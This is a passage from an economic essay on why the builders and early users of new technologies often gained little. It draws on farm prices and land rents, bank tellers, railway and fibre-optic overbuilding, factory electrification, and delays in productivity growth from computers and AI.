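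Total output now rises by 10 per cent. People do not eat much more bread because flour is cheaper, so the price has to fall by more than 10 per cent, say to $4.25, for the whole crop to sell. Farmers with the new seed earn $1,750, less than they earned before anybody had it, and farmers with the old seed lose $2,500. Those still using the old seed must switch or leave. A neighbour often takes over the land of those who leave, so it stays in production and the price does not recover. The cycle repeats when a better seed or a bigger tractor arrives. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), from the Canadian policy institute CAPI, attributes the long-run decline in farm prices to supply usually shifting outwards faster than demand.

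American data fit the first part of this well. According to Gardner's *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the country produced seven times as much farm output at the end of the century as in 1900, with a third of the labour, while real prices of farm products fell by half. The number of farms fell from about 6.4 million in the 1910s to 5.4 million in the 1950s, and the average farm grew from 138 acres to 216. Cotton farming changed faster. The advocacy group FEE counted 1.6 million cotton growers in 1940 and about 850,000 in the late 1950s, while yields rose from 250 to 400 pounds an acre.

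Farms produced seven times the output at half the price, which is about three and a half times the real revenue, so the industry did sell its extra output. Farmers as a group kept little of that revenue. Their gross and net income moved together until about 1950. Levins (2001) shows in *An Essay on Farm Income* that between 1960 and 1998, when farm output almost doubled, net income no longer followed gross income in any consistent way. Gardner, however, finds that the farms that remained in 2000 had far more income and wealth than farms in the "golden age" early in the century, both absolutely and compared with other households. The treadmill seems to describe falling prices and farmers leaving better than it describes the incomes of those who stayed. The remaining farmers had taken over other people's land and could spread the cost of machinery across it, and an average taken in 2000 leaves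 out everyone who had gone.

Levins gives another reason why farmers gained so little: landowners took much of the money. A tractor sells for roughly what it costs to make, but nobody can make more farmland, so the price of land depends on what farmers can earn from it. In Levins's example, an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord. One farmer offers $10 in rent and would keep $90. Another will work for $80 and offers $20. The bidding continues until somebody offers $80 and keeps $20, just enough to stay in farming. If the price of corn rises or corn becomes cheaper to grow, farmers bid more for land the next year, and the landlord gets that gain too.

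The figures partly support Levins. Net farm income in 1997 was less than three times its 1951 level, while the income of landlords who did not farm had risen tenfold. But fewer farms were sharing the net income by 1997, so the average farm did better than the total suggests. Landlords' income also rose partly because they owned more of the land. Levins explains that children who had left for the city inherited their parents' fields and rented them out. By around 2000, over 40 per cent of American farmland was rented, and nearly 60 per cent in Iowa. Corn growing in south-western Minnesota is a cleaner comparison because it is measured per acre. The farmer's profit there did not exceed the landlord's rent in any year from 1983 to 1997.

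In Cochrane's account, the savings from new technology go to consumers, and in Levins's they go to landlords. Any part of the savings that lowers the price of corn can't also be bid into rents. Real prices fell by half and land incomes rose, so both groups evidently received a share. In *Farm Real Estate Value Patterns in the United States, 1930-1962*, Rossmiller (1965) found that rising productivity was pushing up the income from land, and that land prices were still below what farmers could afford to pay when they bought land to expand. Government price supports and direct payments also raised farm revenue for much of this time, and nobody can say exactly how the treadmill would have run without them.

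The distinction mattered less for farmers who owned their land, because they received both the $20 and the $80. This probably explains some of the wealth Gardner found among the survivors. Farmers who rented had no protection from rivals and no share in the scarce input.

Factors other than efficiency also affected which farmers the treadmill removed. Black farmers' share of American farm operators fell from 14 per cent in 1920 to 4 per cent in 1969. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, link the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. Even a good farmer could not adopt new technology early without being able to borrow, and Cochrane's theory implies that late adopters lose.

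### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s, and there were more than 400,000 by the mid-2010s. They did much of a teller's routine work. Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* that the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The two changes together imply about 93 per cent as many urban tellers as before, so the new branches offset most of the loss. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services to customers they knew.

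The number of tellers nationally rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to a case study by the University of Michigan's Ford School. An article in Fortune (2026), which uses the case to argue that AI may destroy fewer jobs than people expect, describes the number as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came before cash machines were common. Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) attributes a surge in bank employment from the 1970s to the early 1980s partly to deregulation. Cash machines made branches cheaper, but it is hard to say how many of the new branches banks would have opened without them.

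Bessen attributes the expansion to competition for market share, so it is doubtful that the banks earned more from it. If two banks each open a branch to win the other's customers, they end up with more branches and the same customers. Teller numbers do not measure what the branches earned, but the pattern fits Steiner and Teixeira's judgement that no bank could keep the gains from cash machines.

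Bessen wrote in 2016 that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, but that claim is now out of date. The United States had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak in 2010 and roughly 20,000 fewer by 2023 (Richmond Fed, 2025). Commercial banks alone went from 82,965 branches in 2012 to 69,996 in 2023, a decline that Colson (2024), a payments specialist at the Atlanta Fed, attributes to online and mobile banking. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, measure a 19 per cent fall between 2014 and 2024. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* estimates that more than 340,000 teller jobs remain, nearly 30 per cent fewer than in 2010. The fall would be over 40 per cent from the Ford School's figure of 600,000, so the two sources evidently count different jobs, but the decline is steep by either measure.

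Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but customers still had to visit a branch for most other business until online and mobile banking let them do without one. Bessen's model assumes that a product has no close substitute that is improving quickly, and this stopped being true for branches. It had also stopped being true for carriages when cars became cheap. American factories made 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921, and building carriages more cheaply would not have made much difference.

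Bank branches lost value unevenly. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) finds that from 2001 to 2023, branch openings and closures were both more common where customers use digital banking heavily and move their savings in search of better interest rates. In other places, customers leave their savings in place at low rates, and the bank earns the difference between those rates and what it could get elsewhere. Existing banks keep their branches there, and new ones tend to stay away because such customers are hard to win over. The branches that lasted were therefore mostly those with some protection from rivals.

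American banks have recently begun to open more branches than they close. They had 535 more at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, and added another 50 in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *US branch cuts bottom out as the focus turns to high-value relationships*. JPMorgan Chase, which is adding branches, wants them to give advice more than to handle transactions. Tellers are unlikely to benefit as they did in the 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will fall by 13 per cent, from 339,200 in 2025 to about 294,500 in 2035, according to eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*.

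## What happened to the companies that built railways and fibre networks ahead of demand?

Unlike the mills, farms and banks that used new technology, railway companies built it, and a railway earns almost nothing until the track reaches somewhere people want to go. The companies that laid optical fibre between American cities in the late 1990s were in the same position. In both cases traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew much faster. Most shareholders in the new companies lost heavily, while other people went on using the track and some of what the fibre companies had laid.

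### Railways

Each new railway line in Britain needed Parliament's approval, because the company had to be able to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Companies built only about half of the approved miles, but the network still tripled, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851. An index of railway share prices fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares that had started at £50 and once reached £120, but were down to £20 by late 1849.

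The railways did find customers. Their total revenue roughly doubled, from £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851, but they had three times as many miles to pay for. These totals are calculated by multiplying the miles in service by the revenue per mile for each year, as listed in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

The new lines also cost more than their promoters had promised. On average, promoters forecast that a mile would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year, with about 40 per cent of that going on running the trains, leaving £1,200, a return of 6 per cent. In practice, construction cost about 50 per cent more, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower, and running costs took half of revenue. At £30,000 a mile and £1,300 of revenue, the profit is £650, or 2.2 per cent, when government bonds paid about 3 per cent. Either the extra building cost or the missing revenue alone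 would have cut the return to about 4 per cent.

Investors had some reason for their optimism. Odlyzko (2012) points out in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* that a smaller railway boom in the 1830s had also looked like a disaster for several years but eventually paid more than government bonds. People who sold in the slump of the late 1830s missed those gains.

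Established railways, which already had profitable lines, also expanded. Campbell and Turner (2015) argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that these companies had little choice. The two economists entered every station in the 1843 and 1850 timetables into a computer, then removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still make their journeys by another route. In 1843, 67 per cent of the stretches had no substitute. By 1850, only 18 per cent of those same stretches had none. Campbell and Turner compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each railway had to expand because its rivals did, much as Buffett's mills had to buy looms.

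McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, argues instead that the established railways began the expansion and carried out most of it. If so, they were partly responding to a threat they had created themselves. It is hard to choose between the two accounts because nobody can observe what would have happened to a large railway that did not expand. In both accounts, expansion went badly for shareholders. According to Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, the ten largest railways increased their mileage by 110 per cent between 1847 and 1850 but their receipts by only 44 per cent, and dividends per share fell.

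Some people made money from the railways. Large companies bought or leased smaller lines at prices that assumed high profits, so the sellers gained at the buyers' expense. Investors who held bonds or preference shares, which pay a fixed return before ordinary shareholders get anything, nearly always did well too. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) found that the biggest gains on new companies went to people who subscribed before trading began and sold soon afterwards. The paper also found that many more Great Western Railway shareholders lost than gained between 1843 and 1848, though merchants and other business people gained more often than they lost.

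American railways relied more on borrowing. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), they sold bonds to pay for new lines until there were more bonds than buyers. Many railways went bankrupt, one of the biggest banks in New York failed with them, and the panic of 1873 followed. After another panic in 1893, the Erie, the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe all failed. By the middle of the decade, roughly a quarter of the country's track was in receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run the business while owners and creditors settle who gets what. The trains kept running, but bondholders usually accepted lower interest payments, and shareholders often had to put in more money to keep a stake.

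### How fibre capacity grew 500 times

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. A carrier, meaning a company that sells access to a communications network, can increase a strand's capacity by sending the pulses faster. It can also send several colours of light through the strand at once, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing. Each colour comes from its own laser and carries its own data. Equipment at one end merges the colours, and equipment at the other end separates them, as a prism splits white light.

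Suppose a strand carries one colour of light at 2.5 gigabits a second. Twenty-five colours at 10 gigabits each would carry 250 gigabits, a hundred times as much. The carrier would have to replace the equipment at the ends and the amplifiers along the route, but it wouldn't have to dig up the cable. A company that had laid enough fibre to meet its own forecasts could therefore have enough, a few years later, to meet every other company's forecasts as well.

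Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the miles of fibre in the American long-distance network grew about fivefold and the amount each fibre could carry grew about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

The 500 is what the network could have carried with the newest equipment on every strand. Carriers left most strands dark, with no equipment attached, so the capacity ready for use grew much less. But lighting a strand costs far less than laying one, and buyers knew any carrier could light more.

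A fourfold rise in demand looks low for the years when the internet took off. The reason is that the internet was only a small part of long-distance traffic in 1997. Most of the network carried telephone calls and the private data lines that companies leased between their offices. Projecting Odlyzko's growth rates forward for four years gives almost exactly his total:

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
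|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The internet's growth rate is the least certain number, because most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret and Odlyzko had to extrapolate from limited evidence. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was growing by 200 per cent a year rather than 100. At that rate, total demand would have grown about tenfold instead of fourfold, still far below 500-fold.

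Companies laid about $90 billion of fibre between 1997 and 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. By April 2001 they were using less than 3 per cent of the long-distance backbone, down from 15 per cent in 1988. Carriers need spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, so low use is normal, but this was low even by the industry's standards.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many people in the industry believed that demand was growing far faster than this. Odlyzko (2010) traced one version of the claim in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 attributed to the internet carrier UUNet an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days. It cited a paper by Inktomi, a software company, which attributed the figure to UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Odlyzko later explained that for most of the period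 from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were talking about UUNet's capacity, not its traffic. Others had repeated a claim about one company's network as a claim about demand across the whole internet.

The claim is hard to believe even as a claim about capacity. UUNet said in 2001 that it had enough high-capacity line to circle the earth ten times, or roughly 250,000 miles. O'Dell thought capacity had to grow eightfold each year. Six years of such growth from the end of 1994 would mean that UUNet had started with about one mile of line, which is absurdly short for a national carrier. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, puts it at an eighth of a mile, but that takes seven years of growth.

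The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months had been true for a while. Traffic on the American backbone, the main long-distance part of the internet, rose nearly a hundredfold, from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996. It then went back to roughly doubling each year, reaching 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000. If it had doubled every three months from 1994 onwards, it would have reached about 250 million terabytes that month. Every American internet user would have had to receive 5 megabits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could manage about one two-hundredth of that speed at best.

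The fibre companies' plans were a sensible response to the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the claim was false. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 25,000 times in four years and total long-distance demand about 2,500 times, so a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too little. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, made this argument to financial analysts in 2000. He cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

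The number could be checked at the time. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their lower estimate in 1998, and a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey later reached a similar one. Odlyzko was then working at AT&T, which competed with the new carriers, but his figures fit data from networks whose operators had no stake in the matter. The Swiss academic network, for example, tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth trend, which averaged 88 per cent a year between 1996 and early 2001. The link's users were universities that didn't pay by the amount they sent, so this is evidence that traffic does not automatically grow to fill spare capacity, but not about how customers respond to a lower price.

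### Falling prices

A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography reported in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) quotes the same firm for a price below $150,000 in the first quarter of 2002. Both 2002 figures are probably right, since TeleGeography found that the highest price for a given link was often four times the lowest.

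The price of these links fell 89 per cent in two years, from $1.8 million to $194,000, so carriers would have had to sell more than nine times as much capacity to keep their revenue from them. Demand that grows fourfold in four years only doubles in two, which would leave carriers with little more than a fifth of that revenue. The actual loss came more slowly because many customers had longer contracts at older prices.

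Prices could fall so far because most of a network's cost comes before the first customer. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 10 per cent to build a cable that costs $5 million a year to run. It needs $15 million a year to cover interest and running costs. If competition from rival cables cuts its revenue to $7 million, it will keep selling, because that leaves $2 million after running costs and an idle cable would earn nothing. But it cannot pay the $10 million of interest, so it goes bankrupt.

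But a new owner who buys the cable for $10 million earns $2 million a year on it, a return of 20 per cent, at the same prices that ruined the builder. The new owner can also afford to cut prices further, which puts pressure on any competitor that still has its old debts. Gerena expected this in 2002, when several bankrupt carriers were preparing to return to the market with capacity to sell. Some buyers did get very low prices. Robert Atkinson, a telecommunications researcher at Columbia University, said that companies could buy assets for "one cent on the dollar", though he was speaking generally, not about a particular sale.

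### Global Crossing, 360networks and WorldCom

Global Crossing built the first transatlantic cable that did not belong to a group of established telephone companies. It planned to sell capacity to newer carriers, which the established companies would otherwise have overcharged. Its business plan realistically assumed that demand would roughly double each year, as it was then doing. Odlyzko learned of this assumption when lawyers consulted him on court cases after the crash, according to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023).

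Global Crossing wrongly expected that rivals would struggle to get the special undersea fibre, the cable-laying ships and the permits. Rivals got all three, and many entered the market because they believed the much higher forecasts of demand. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land also contributed to its failure. Its case suggests that bad forecasts alone don't explain the crash. A company can forecast demand correctly and still fail if its competitors overestimate demand, because their cables lower the price it gets.

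Global Crossing's debt left it little time to recover. Odlyzko (2002), in *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world*, puts that debt at more than twice the company's annual revenue, while the local telephone company SBC owed less than 40 per cent of its revenue. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, Global Crossing would have paid at least 16 per cent of its revenue in interest, and SBC about 3 per cent. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

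360networks, a Canadian fibre company, had already done so in June 2001. Odlyzko groups the two as companies without a stable customer base in a market that others could easily enter.

WorldCom, by contrast, had millions of paying customers through UUNet and the long-distance telephone business MCI, both of which it owned. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, shortly after admitting to accounting fraud. Payments to other carriers for the use of their lines are an ordinary running cost and should lower profit at once, but WorldCom had recorded $3.8 billion of them as investment, which a company can spread over many years. The known total of false entries later rose to about $11 billion.

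The fraud did not cause the fall in prices. Other carriers went bankrupt in the same market without a scandal on that scale, and long-distance calling had a separate problem. By 2002 carriers were selling call minutes to each other for under a penny and charging households about ten times as much, a gap that Odlyzko thought would not survive competition. The false accounts hid the effect on WorldCom's profits and let it keep raising money, which probably prolonged the oversupply. Because of them, shareholders also learned of the problem much later than they should have.

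According to Odlyzko, the questionable accounting at Global Crossing came later, as competition arose. The order was similar in the 1840s. George Hudson, the most powerful British railway manager, falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders. Other railways used a legal trick, counting revenue from the open parts of a new branch but paying no dividends on the branch's shares until all of it was open. This made the dividends on older shares look healthier than they were. Odlyzko thinks both practices temporarily disguised poor returns caused by high costs and low revenue.

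### Services grew while suppliers crashed

Odlyzko estimates that the total revenue of companies selling telephone and data services kept growing by 5 to 10 per cent a year through the crash. The Dallas Fed puts worldwide growth in 2001 at about 8 per cent. In Odlyzko's view, the only crash was among the companies that made switches, lasers and cable.

An index of equipment makers' shares fell by 86 per cent between March 2000 and September 2001, wiping out $793 billion. In 2001 Nortel announced 49,000 job cuts, more than half of its staff, and Lucent announced nearly 45,000, about 40 per cent of its workforce.

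Suppliers suffered more because their sales depend on how fast a network is growing, whereas a carrier's sales depend on how much traffic it carries. If a carrier expands its network from 100 units to 150 in one year, it buys 50 units of equipment. If it needs only 160 the next year, it buys 10. The supplier's sales to the carrier fall by 80 per cent even though the carrier's business is still growing by 7 per cent.

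Odlyzko's total hides large differences between carriers, however. An index of long-distance companies' shares fell by 65 per cent, and he describes the crash as devastating for the new carriers. The growth came from elsewhere, above all mobile phones. The average price of a mobile call fell from 44 cents a minute in 1994 to 12 cents in 2001, but the number of American subscribers rose from 43 million at the end of 1996 to an estimated 115 million at the end of 2001, and revenue boomed. Like cotton cloth in the early nineteenth century, mobile service was something many people wanted and did not yet have, whereas businesses that already had a line between their offices did not need many more just because prices fell.

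### Who earned from the cheap capacity

Customers gained from the low prices straight away. Odlyzko found that as links became cheaper, companies leased faster ones and left them mostly idle, because they wanted quick responses. Internet retailers and services also got a cheap way to reach their customers.

Smaller carriers could expand without building networks ahead of demand. US LEC, a phone company based in North Carolina, leased capacity on other companies' networks wherever its customers wanted to communicate. It moved customers to its own lines only when there was enough traffic to make that profitable.

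Households gained less at first. Charges for local telephone service rose by 14 per cent between 1998 and 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. The excess capacity was between cities, and most homes still depended on one local telephone company for the wire to the house. The big local companies came through the crash better than any other carriers. Like farm landlords, they had the advantage of controlling what was hardest to copy, in their case the local part of the network. Cheap long-distance capacity was also more useful to them than to the companies that had built it.

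Much of the fibre laid around 2000 may never have earned anything. Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry is that carriers never lit a lot of it because better fibre came on the market, though he said he lacked real data on this. Some of the empty conduits did prove useful, since a pipe with a right of way between two cities does not go out of date, unlike Berkshire's looms, which ended up as scrap. Carriers often buried four plastic pipes at once and ran cable through only one, so they could later pull newer fibre through the other three without digging again.

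The networks changed hands as their first owners failed. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and the telephone company Verizon bought it in 2006. Level 3 avoided bankruptcy. In 2005 it bought the network that had belonged to the bankrupt Williams Communications, and in 2011 it bought Global Crossing. CenturyLink, a telephone company, bought Level 3 in 2017 and renamed itself Lumen in 2020.

Level 3 survived and its network was busy, but investors who bought its shares in early 2000, at more than $100 each, still lost more than 95 per cent. CenturyLink's offer was worth $66.50 a share when it was announced, but Level 3 had by then merged every fifteen old shares into one, so the offer came to $4.43 for each share held in 2000.

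In August 2024 Lumen announced $5 billion of new contracts, mostly to connect data centres for AI, and by November the total was $8.5 billion. These contracts may prove an exception to the pattern of building ahead of demand, because customers signed them before Lumen installed the fibre. Those customers therefore bear more of the risk that the traffic will not come than Global Crossing's customers did. The contracts were large for a company whose annual revenue was about $13 billion and had been shrinking for years, but they run for many years and much of the money pays for construction. To supply the new cable, Lumen reserved a tenth of the fibre that Corning, the largest maker, would produce over two years, and planned to pull much of it through conduits that it already owned.

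## Were the poor returns a failure or only a delay?

Some of the conduits that carriers buried around 2000 came into use twenty years later, long after the shareholders who paid for them had lost their money. Firms that use a new technology but don't build it may also have to wait for returns. The economic historian Paul David argued that a factory or office designed around an old technology gains little from a new one until its managers reorganise the work, and that this can take decades. If so, poor early results are part of the changeover and only weak evidence of the technology's eventual value.

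### Electric motors in factories built for steam

David's main case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) was the electric motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine in most nineteenth-century factories. The engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. A breakdown could stop the whole factory. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

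American factories began using electric motors in 1883, and at first their owners put a motor where the engine had been. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. During the 1890s some firms gave each department its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, and an idle department could switch its motor off. A few firms put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive.

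Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so total costs fell by less than 1 per cent. The larger gains came from unit drive, because managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere, and buildings could be lighter and better lit. Firms also no longer needed to stack several floors around one engine, and David emphasised the move to single-storey plants. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen electricity and were telling other engineers about it, so the reports probably leave out some disappointments.

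Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the change took:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 per cent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades but then rose by half. Electricity was probably not the only cause. Assembly lines spread in the same years, though they too needed machines that could be placed anywhere in a factory. The economy was also recovering from a war.

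Several things slowed factories' move to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. Toolmakers went on building machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest had adapted only 30 per cent of their lathes for unit drive. Unit drive also required buying five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

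David wrote that the electrification of factories was "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" and gained momentum only after 1914–17. Rinehart (2026) quotes this passage in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* and attributes the timing to looser regulation. The supply of electricity seems a better explanation. Utilities provided the power for 36 per cent of factories' motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919. A small firm that could not afford a generator could therefore build a plant around motors.

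Owners who waited to switch to electricity may have had good reason. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2007) treat a plant's productivity as depending on both its technology and what its staff have learned about running it. Suppose an experienced steam plant makes 100 units a day, and a new electric plant makes 80 in its first year and 10 more each year as its staff learn. The owner of the steam plant loses output for two years by switching. The owner of a badly run steam plant that makes 70 units gains at once, so the firms that are best at the old method have the most reason to delay.

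Atkeson and Kehoe set the speed of learning in their model using data on how American plants develop as they age, and the model reproduced the slow spread of electricity. But they found that other technologies would spread as slowly only if firms had built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology. So not every important invention has to bring a long delay. A delay can also happen because the machine itself isn't ready. Rinehart cites research on tractors, which Wheat Belt farmers adopted in the 1920s but which took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt, because early models suited only a narrow range of jobs.

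### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that offices in the 1980s resembled factories in 1900. He drew the parallel at greater length in *Computer and Dynamo*, where he also stressed that such transitions depend on accidents of history, so the comparison can't be used to date the gains from computers.

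The productivity rise came a few years later. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). This supports David's comparison, which he made before the rise began. But growth then fell to 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016, and the economist Robert Gordon regards the faster decade as a one-off.

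Studies of individual firms point to reorganisation more directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, computers added about as much to output as their cost would predict, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to slow and costly changes in how firms worked, which made the computers more useful. Some of the difference could also be statistical, because errors in the data matter less over longer periods.

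*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) compared multinationals operating in Europe, where productivity had not sped up as it had in the United States. American-owned firms got more output from the same technology than other foreign-owned firms, mainly because of how they hired, promoted and rewarded people. Both groups worked in the same countries and could buy the same computers, so differences in equipment cannot easily explain the gap.

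By the 2010s productivity growth was slow again, although AI was improving quickly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four explanations. Hopes for the technology might be false, or statisticians might be failing to measure its benefits. A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting part of them in the fight for a share, as with targeted advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. Or firms might still be reorganising, which they judged the most convincing. David had already argued that over-optimism, poor measurement and slow learning should be expected together while a technology of this kind is spreading.

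Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that past growth is a poor guide to future growth. In American data since 1948, an extra percentage point of growth in one decade went with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, and the link was not statistically significant. Slow growth now is therefore little reason to expect slow growth later, but this doesn't show that growth will pick up. The delay argument is also hard to refute while people are still waiting, since anyone can say that a disappointing technology needs more time. Electricity and computers are the famous cases because the gains eventually arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves mention nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter.

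### Why measured productivity dips first

Reorganising work around a new technology takes working hours. Official statistics count those hours but miss much of what they produce, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve.

The ten-person firm can illustrate it. Suppose a tool will eventually let each worker finish 13 jobs a month instead of 10, but only after the firm has rewritten its procedures and retrained its staff. Some of them spend the first three years on that. The last column treats their work as an investment, valued at the number of jobs they could have finished instead:

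| Year | Staff doing jobs | Staff reorganising | Jobs a month | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 108 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 130 | 13.0 | 13 |

Measured productivity falls by 20 per cent in the first year, although nobody is working less effectively. It then rises by more than 20 per cent in each of the last two years, while productivity on the fuller measure rises by 8 or 9 per cent. The official figure is therefore too low at first and later grows too fast.

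In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the same three economists estimated this effect from companies' share prices, on the theory that investors pay for good organisation as well as for buildings and machines. After adding the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. The method depends on investors being roughly right, and during the telecom bubble they were wrong for years.

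The dip affects the firm's finances as well as the measurements, because the firm still pays ten salaries in the first year but has only 80 jobs to sell.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate of the delay

In a note of 1 July 2026, the Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated how long the dip lasted in the computer era by comparing industries that invested different amounts in information and communications technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that the investment was a modest drag on productivity growth for the first four years and made little difference for the next four. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

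According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the 0.6 points are the effect on an industry's productivity growth when its investment in the technology rises by one percentage point of its capital stock. The figure does not measure the boost that computers gave to the whole economy.

Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecom equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s. The internet and mobile phones were not very useful until many people had them. Each dollar of hardware also needed at least $1.70 of other investment, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in reorganising work. Spending on reorganisation did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The industries that spent most on redesigning work gained the most, ahead of the earliest adopters and the biggest buyers of hardware.

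All of this evidence comes from one episode. In the late 1990s, twelve years after the investments of the mid-1980s, the whole American economy was booming and chips were getting much cheaper. We can't tell from one case how much of the delay was due to the technology and how much to conditions at the time.

Lichtenberg applies the same schedule to AI by adding its intervals to 2022, when ChatGPT was launched, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. The study notes that AI might be faster, because the cost of using AI models has fallen more quickly than the price of personal computers did, and a company can benefit from AI without waiting for everyone else to adopt it. Goldman Sachs' *China's advances could boost AI impact on global GDP* had earlier assumed that AI would begin to show in American productivity figures in 2027 and have its greatest effect in the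 early 2030s. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* compares AI with electric motors and personal computers, whose productivity booms began once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. Devine's figure of 53 per cent for motors in 1919 fits this well.

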